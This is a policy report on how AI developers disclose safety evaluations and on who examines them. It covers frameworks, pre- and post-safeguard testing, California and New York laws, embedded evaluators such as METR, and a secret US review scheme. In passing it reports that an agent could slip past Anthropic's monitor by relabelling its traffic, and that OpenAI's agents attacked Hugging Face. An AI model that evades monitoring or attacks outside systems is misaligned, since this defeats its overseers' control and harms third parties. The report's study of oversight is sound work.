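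Publication also lets readers check the study itself. Its abstract gives the combined score as 54%, but its table of overall results gives 51%. The totals differ because the paper gives two figures, 39% and 28%, for the best combined score in risk analysis, one of four equally weighted groups of criteria. OpenAI scored 28% in that group, so someone may have entered the leading company's score by mistake instead of the combined one. Any reader with the published tables can find the error, though it hardly affects the conclusion.

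The study has larger limitations. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a careless company with impressive promises scores higher than a careful one with a vague document. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also reflect whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company that set a danger threshold far too high could still earn good marks. Stelling and colleagues belong to SaferAI, which helped to write the third-ranked framework, G42's.

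### Results before and after safeguards

The frameworks contain no test results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a reader needs two sets of them. Results from a model without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by stealing the weights or defeating the protections. Results from the finished product show how often it helps someone who makes a dangerous request. Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, draw different conclusions from each combination:

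| | Finished model reliably refuses | Finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Likely safe to sell, or to release with its weights | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe to offer through the company's servers, if the weights are secure | Not ready for release in any form |

Either result alone can mislead. Model K's public summary doesn't specify whether its 44% was measured with or without the model's refusals, so a reader could not place Model K in this table.

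*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same team, applies the method to four models. The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemical knowledge with a public set of questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on knowledge and also complied with fewer than 15%. These models are old now, and the team chose its danger thresholds only for illustration. The exercise still shows the value of a public test, because it let four people compare three companies' products without waiting for the companies to do it.

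Bowen and colleagues want developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. They want the public to get at least a statement of whether the model crossed a dangerous threshold, but they don't ask companies to publish everything. This is close to depositing the full file and publishing a summary. Their argument shows which numbers a useful summary would need, but it doesn't by itself show that everyone needs the transcripts.

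### California's case for telling the public

In the California Report, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure over disclosure to government alone. Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have limited staff. If companies must also publish their safety practices, and outsiders verify them, a company that falls behind will attract attention. The hope is that this produces a "race to the top".

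Much of the historical evidence for publishing everything concerns companies that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while publicly encouraging doubt, and oil companies did much the same with accurate forecasts of global warming. These cases are good reasons not to leave evidence with the company alone, but they are weaker evidence against a deposit, because a health regulator that held the tobacco companies' research would have been in a very different position from one that had never seen it. Medicine offers a closer comparison, because its regulators have long held trial data that doctors could not read.

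In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues also accept that confidential disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor may sometimes be appropriate, particularly for commercial secrets. But they think companies are still so secretive that they could publish much more before running into any real conflict with security or competition. For example, companies could publish general descriptions of risk and facts that competitors already know.

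The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much companies withhold. Its researchers, mostly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, award up to 100 points for what a company makes public about its main model, from training data to effects on society. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported its results as current in October 2026.

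| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Contacted companies that agreed to submit a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not asked |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 74% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 30% |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

The drop in the average score exaggerates how much less companies are disclosing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them. The 2024 average was also higher because companies published new information in the reports they wrote for the Index. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its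 score was among the highest.

For safety evidence, the detailed findings matter more than the average. Companies usually publish some results on abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies. This slightly eases the worry that filing in private discourages publication, but the Code was only months old, and companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign.

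### Does compulsion make documents thinner?

Supporters of the deposit reply that companies will write less if the law forces them to publish. Redwood Research mentions the possibility of a company "burying its head in the sand", and Kolt and colleagues similarly fear that developers would test less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. This gives companies a more specific incentive to write that they "may consider" pausing development at a certain score instead of promising to pause, because they can hardly violate the weaker wording.

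Anthropic's documents fit this prediction. In December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older, voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive. They also found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks during 2025. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Those changes came before the law took effect, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

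The trend continued afterwards. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a Future of Life Institute review in July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. Competition could explain these changes just as well as the law does. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published long and detailed reasons.

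Disclosure of test results seems to have held up better than promises. In 2024, Meta published a single vague sentence on Llama 3.1's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, far less than in its later report on Muse Spark. OpenAI also published an admission about monitoring GPT-6 Astra, which a company trying to publish as little as possible would have left out. But two companies are too few to settle the matter, and nobody seems to have systematically compared the length or contents of system cards from before and after the law.

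Confidentiality doesn't guarantee frankness either. When METR sent its questions to the four companies, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR saw them, even though the companies could redact anything before publication. The companies may have been cautious because a public report would follow, but lawyers would probably also check answers sent to a regulator that could fine them.

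The risk that companies will publish less detailed documents therefore looks most serious where they choose their own wording and the law punishes them for breaking their commitments. Requiring them to publish specific numbers, such as test scores with and without safeguards, would leave them less room to be vague, though they could still choose an easy test.

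## The case for leaving the full record with the developer and having it examined

An outsider who can see how a company ran a test will usually notice if the test was too easy, and that outsider doesn't have to work for the state. One scheme therefore has no government archive. The developer keeps its complete record, explains whatever it removes before publication, and lets qualified examiners compare the published version with the original.

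In 2025, Anthropic proposed the publishing half of such a scheme as a model for legislation. Under its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a company would publish its policy for limiting catastrophic risk and would release a system card with each new model. It could remove trade secrets, other confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, but it would have to identify each redaction or omission in the public version and briefly justify it.

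That would change Model K's summary. The developer could leave out the three wordings that got past the filter, but it would have to say that it had removed some successful attacks because readers could reuse them. It would also need a permitted reason to leave out the 53%, and embarrassment isn't one. However, the system card need only summarise the tests, so the developer could argue that a summary never had to include the 53% and that there was no omission to explain.

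The proposal has few provisions for examining the record. Companies would have to keep copies of their policies for five years, but they would not have to keep their test records or give outsiders access. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations after the company had 30 days to correct them. The evidence might be gone by the time anyone asked whether a redaction was justified.

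### California and New York compared

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn much of this into law. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the documents that the two laws require developers to publish as identical. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the Californian text on most of the other points.

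| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published by large developers | A frontier AI framework; with each new model, a report summarising risk assessments, results and the part played by outside evaluators | The same |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The same |
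| Explanation of redactions | Their character and justification | The same |
| Unredacted text | The developer keeps it for five years | The same |
| Sent to the state in confidence | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A summary of the same kind, every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
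| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |
| Register of developers | None | A filing every two years on ownership and contacts; the state publishes a list of those that have filed |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The five-year rule improves on Anthropic's draft because a company can no longer cut a passage and then destroy it. But the rule covers only what the company removed from a published document, not the transcripts and score sheets that were never in it, which make up most of the full file. California also requires a company to explain its redactions only as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. This limit is sensible for a dangerous prompt, but a company could abuse it.

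In California and New York, the company keeps the full file instead of depositing it with officials. The public reads a redacted report, and officials receive a separate quarterly summary that covers only the company's internal use of its models. For a model on sale, such as Model K, officials start with the same redacted report as the public. An attorney general who suspected a false statement could presumably demand the unredacted text, but in Model K's case the grounds for suspicion would be the 53%, which is in the part officials haven't seen.

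New York may be able to go further without a new statute. Morrison Foerster points out that the state Department of Financial Services office that oversees the Act has broad power to make rules and can add reporting requirements.

### The clause New York dropped

The New York legislature had originally chosen something closer to a deposit. The bill it passed in June 2025 required large developers to write a safety and security protocol, much like a frontier AI framework, and to publish a redacted copy. They had to keep the unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward. On request, they had to show the protocol to the attorney general or the state's homeland security division with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers also had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

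The amended Act has no such right of access. The legislature also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Morrison Foerster says the amendments overall align the Act more closely with California, which may make it easier for companies to comply in several states.

The lost clause would have required very little of the state. Officials would not have needed a secure archive, since the company would have kept the protocol until they asked for it, and they could have asked without suspecting wrongdoing. The clause had an important limit, because a protocol describes what a company intends to do and contains few results. Still, an official could have used the protocol to check routinely whether a company's redactions matched the reasons given for them. Neither state's law now provides for anyone to make that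 check.

### Auditors by law and by promise

Illinois has partly filled this gap. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance" every year, starting in 2028. Another Morrison Foerster note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law with such a requirement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause, which limits the audit to the duties in one section of the Act. An auditor could probably check whether Model K's developer did the further testing that its framework promised for any score above 50%, but the clause's wording does not require the auditor to consider whether 50% was a sensible threshold.

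At the federal level, there is only a promise of outside review. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open how the companies should conduct the reviews, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story from October 2026.

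Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer the fullest answer to that question. They argue that publication alone cannot earn justified trust, because many details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. They also don't want to depend entirely on governments to have the necessary skill, staff and speed. They propose that private auditors, commercial and non-profit, would inspect the models' internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of decisions, and would interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

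Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. At their first AI Assurance Level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So an auditor who visited Model K's developer today could still miss a second set of results that the company was determined to hide. An official reading a deposited file could miss them too, and would have fewer chances to find them.

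### What examiners find inside

METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 is good evidence that examiners can find things no file would contain. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitor completely by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. METR also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day.

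Anthropic couldn't have deposited a description of these faults, because it didn't know about them. An official with its complete file would have read about a monitoring system that appeared to work. The clearest advantage of examination over a deposit is that examiners can check documents against working systems.

Examiners can also ask the developer about what they read. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, it received draft criticisms from the company's own stress-testing team and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages missing from the public version of the text it was reviewing and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The public doesn't always benefit directly from such answers. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic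 to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment depended on, but could not publish the replies.

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a company that receives the questions on its servers can read them and could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, while Google's assets stayed hidden from AVERI. The method relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographic proof of the program it is running. Both sides still had to trust Google for part of the process, but the pilot suggests that some examinations can work without either side revealing its secrets.

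### What the examiner may tell the public

An examination helps outsiders only if they hear about it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication, applied here to the invented Model K:

| Level | What the public would learn about Model K |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that anyone had looked |
| Statement that a review occurred | Who examined the developer, why and when |
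| Summary report | That the model crossed the developer's threshold in one run, what the evaluators could and couldn't see, and what they recommend |
| Detailed report | Also the 44% and 53% scores, how the testers obtained each, and the evaluators' reasoning, without the hazardous question or the three wordings |

The paper warns that a bare statement could falsely reassure readers, who may take the visit itself as a sign that all was well. It recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, and would publish its response to each recommendation. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The paper also discusses an "exit clause", which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the review had happened.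 This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a rule on redaction. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. As Charnock and colleagues summarise his terms, a developer could remove four kinds of material from the evaluators' report:

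- information that would weaken security
- legally privileged information
- commercially sensitive information
- confidential information belonging to third parties

Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) also quotes Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish without the company's editorial control. Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) singles out the passage where he explains why, conceding that in Anthropic's own long reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

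The rule would protect the 53% result on Model K, which is unfavourable but fits none of the four categories. It would give less protection to an unfavourable finding that is also commercially sensitive. That category is broad, and an evaluator may need to cite information that falls within it, such as a company's computing budget or training methods.

Anthropic put the promise into practice in October through an arrangement with METR, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which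 METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest, which is similar to an employee's. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, whose virology test appeared earlier in this report, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

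### An examiner who contradicted the summary

The most informative test so far concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

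The public sentence was defensible, much like the 44% in Model K's summary, but it left out how close the estimate was. METR said so publicly in November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Examination succeeded here, because an outsider compared the summary with the record, found the summary misleading in emphasis, and published that conclusion within about three months.

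METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report based on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to see it.

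Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger that worried METR.

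That is a reasonable argument against publication, but a weaker one against telling a government, which doesn't compete with Anthropic. Under the terms of this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Amodei's rule is narrower, but it would probably have allowed many of the same cuts, since McCandlish's first reason was commercial sensitivity.

### The developer chooses, pays and edits

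Critics object that examiners who depend on the developer's goodwill are a weak check, because the developer decides which examiners to admit, often pays them, and can limit what they publish. There is evidence for all three complaints.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its research. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators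 know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, weeks after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence. One of them said Anthropic's position had softened with some evaluators by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work.

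Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that only new evaluators need its approval while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether major redactions were made.

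The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that a company can influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days at OpenAI, but needed six because they found gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. After comments from OpenAI, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report. They stand by their findings and say that these edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that they feared deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

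Examiners also depend on what employees will tell them. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. California's whistleblower protections might not reassure staff. Kodama and Chen list the recipients of protected reports as the attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors and colleagues responsible for risk, which leaves out private evaluators.

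### Making the examiner harder to silence

Defenders of examination can answer that outsiders can at least see when a company has redacted something. METR's reports open with a statement on redactions, and newspapers reported its complaint about the missing evidence on Anthropic's research. The public summary of a deposited file does not have to carry such a warning. Still, outsiders may not see every redaction. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context from its *Frontier Risk Report* without marking each omission.

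The problems of who pays auditors and who chooses them are harder to fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating evaluators between reviews, and requiring a cooling-off period before evaluators join a company they have assessed. These measures are difficult to apply when so few people have the expertise. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, other ways of paying for audits, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the body's standards.

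Legislation could require the developer to be examined. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes both auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. A legal duty would make an evaluator's access depend less on pleasing the company, especially if the law also fixed the grounds for redaction.

Charnock and colleagues propose involving the government in the worst cases. An evaluator who found a serious danger would first tell a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body. If the company still failed to act, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. They expect this last step to be difficult to arrange while examinations remain voluntary. An evaluator at Model K's developer could report the 53% figure to officials this way only if the developer had agreed to it before the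 evaluator arrived.

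## The case for review by government alone

Officials who can test a model themselves don't have to wait for a private evaluator to bring them a worrying result. American officials have tested models since 2024, often before release, and no rule requires anyone to tell the public what they found. The testing began under voluntary agreements between companies and a small testing centre. In June 2026 an executive order added a review in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, has a leading role.

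### The testing centre and its reports

The Commerce Department's testing centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until the administration renamed it in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured speed. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had never been able to use. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could check for the risks of automated cyberattacks, agents that might be hard to control, and help with biological weapons.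 The companies can withdraw at any time, and the centre has no power to block a release.

Government testers don't have to rely on the developer's own results. They could, for example, remove Model K's refusals, ask their own questions and get a score that didn't depend on how hard the developer tried.

The public had no right to see that score. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre still published some of its work, including research on serious security flaws in the freely downloadable models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

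The centre stopped publishing reports on its model reviews in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause them while the officials carried out the new executive order. The officials were worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing in private. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre was still not publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking why in August.

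The centre still publishes advice. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents exceed their instructions. The last, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) In November the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model helps its users. So companies can read the government's advice on testing models and reporting accidents, but not the results of the government's own tests.

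Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish again. He noted that the DeepSeek findings had helped American businesses avoid unsafe software (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Secrecy is especially hard to defend in that case because DeepSeek had given the centre nothing in confidence, and anyone could download the models and look for the same flaws.

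### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

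They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so ordinary customers may have to wait longer. Officials must follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These rules mostly protect the company by limiting what officials can do with its model and whom they can tell.

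The order does not require officials to publish a summary of any review, a list of the models they have examined, or the framework itself. The government gets access to the model but not necessarily to the developer's test records, so the review isn't a deposit. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results, but the order doesn't specify what they must hand over. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, while Model K's developer is worried about biology. Model K could therefore complete the whole review without any official learning of the 53%, unless the testing centre examined it separately.

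Another clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or approval. In practice companies may not feel free to refuse, and two government actions gave them a good reason to volunteer. Ten days after the president signed the order, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Semafor reported that the White House also asked OpenAI late that month to limit its next model to government-approved users.

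### Seven unpublished pages

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. On 4 August officials briefed companies that, according to the AI Now Institute, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said that only participating companies would get the details. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials also said they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

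Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that redactions covered nearly everything of interest.

The government's next answer, on 30 October, contained even less. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with it. One of the 30 records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Twenty-eight others are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The government withheld these messages partly because it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer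 lists.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what an official said in August. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, the government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to classified information. Either the official was mistaken or someone later classified at least part of the framework. The government also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information and its right to protect internal deliberations.

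As of early December 2026, no part of the framework's text appears to be public, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. The White House does announce some of its AI safety plans. On 3 December, it published deadlines for the companies that had signed its accord on outside auditing, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

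### Reasons for secrecy

A good test of hacking ability may be dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, officials might build a realistic copy of the network, including unrepaired flaws. If they drew on the NSA's own experience, the tasks could show foreign intelligence services which techniques the agency knows. The threshold might also reveal what level of attack the government thinks it cannot yet stop. This is inference, since outsiders haven't seen the tests, but it makes a strong case for classifying them.

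Keeping test questions secret also stops models from learning them in advance, and the scores can still be published. Scale AI, a company that built a chemistry test with the government centre, told FedScoop that it withheld the test data for this reason but published some results (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). About 30 models took the 600-question test. They typically got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%.

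Early warning is valuable too. Suppose officials found that a new model could take control of pumps at water companies by exploiting a flaw in common software. With a few weeks' notice, the software's supplier could repair the flaw before most people could use the model. If the government announced the finding immediately, attackers could start looking for the flaw. The order created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate such repairs.

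A columnist for Semafor argues that this head start is the framework's real use, and that it could help American attacks as well as defence. But defenders need secrecy only until they have repaired a flaw, while an agency that wants to exploit it has a reason to keep quiet for much longer. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute worries that the public wouldn't know if companies built harmful capabilities and governments then used them.

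The same columnist thinks the government has little to hide so far, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and compares today's AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which people flew for decades before air travel became reliably safe. On this view a published pass could do harm, since many readers would take "completed the government's review" to mean "safe", even though officials had tested only cyber abilities. That is a good reason not to issue safety certificates but a weaker reason to hide the method, because outsiders are most likely to find mistakes in tests that are new and unproven. The columnist concedes that a completely secret process doesn't inspire confidence, and that regulators don't approve medicines or test cars this way.

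### A trigger that companies can read

Few of the critics object to pre-release testing itself. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review software that could help attackers, but objects that a developer cannot work out beforehand whether the review will apply. The order doesn't define a covered model, so a company has to ask the officials who will do the reviewing.

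De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption. For decades the American government published thresholds for these controls, including key length in bits (longer keys are harder to guess). Exporters could check their products against these thresholds while the government's methods of assessing encryption stayed classified. The rules for computer hardware similarly included published limits on performance.

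The comparison is helpful but imperfect. A company chooses the length of its encryption key, but it has to test a model to learn how well the model hacks, and the government's tests are secret. De Mooy therefore suggests a rough public screen, based on computing power or listed abilities, followed by the classified tests. Computing power is easy to measure before training starts. But a company could stay just below the limit, or make a model much more capable after training with very little extra computing, so officials would have to update the screen. Even a crude screen would give developers more warning than they have now.

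### No appeal, and an advantage for the invited

De Mooy points out that the order also doesn't specify when the 30-day review begins, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Officials would have to give the developer written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. Under the present order, participation is voluntary, so there is no formal refusal to appeal, and a closing clause states that the order creates no enforceable rights.

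In September 2026, more than 25 groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, since officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A small company can hardly plan a launch around rules it has never seen. It may also decide not to volunteer, which would leave the government with less warning.

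Access before release is also worth money. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for joining them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That description fits the events of June better than the text of the order.

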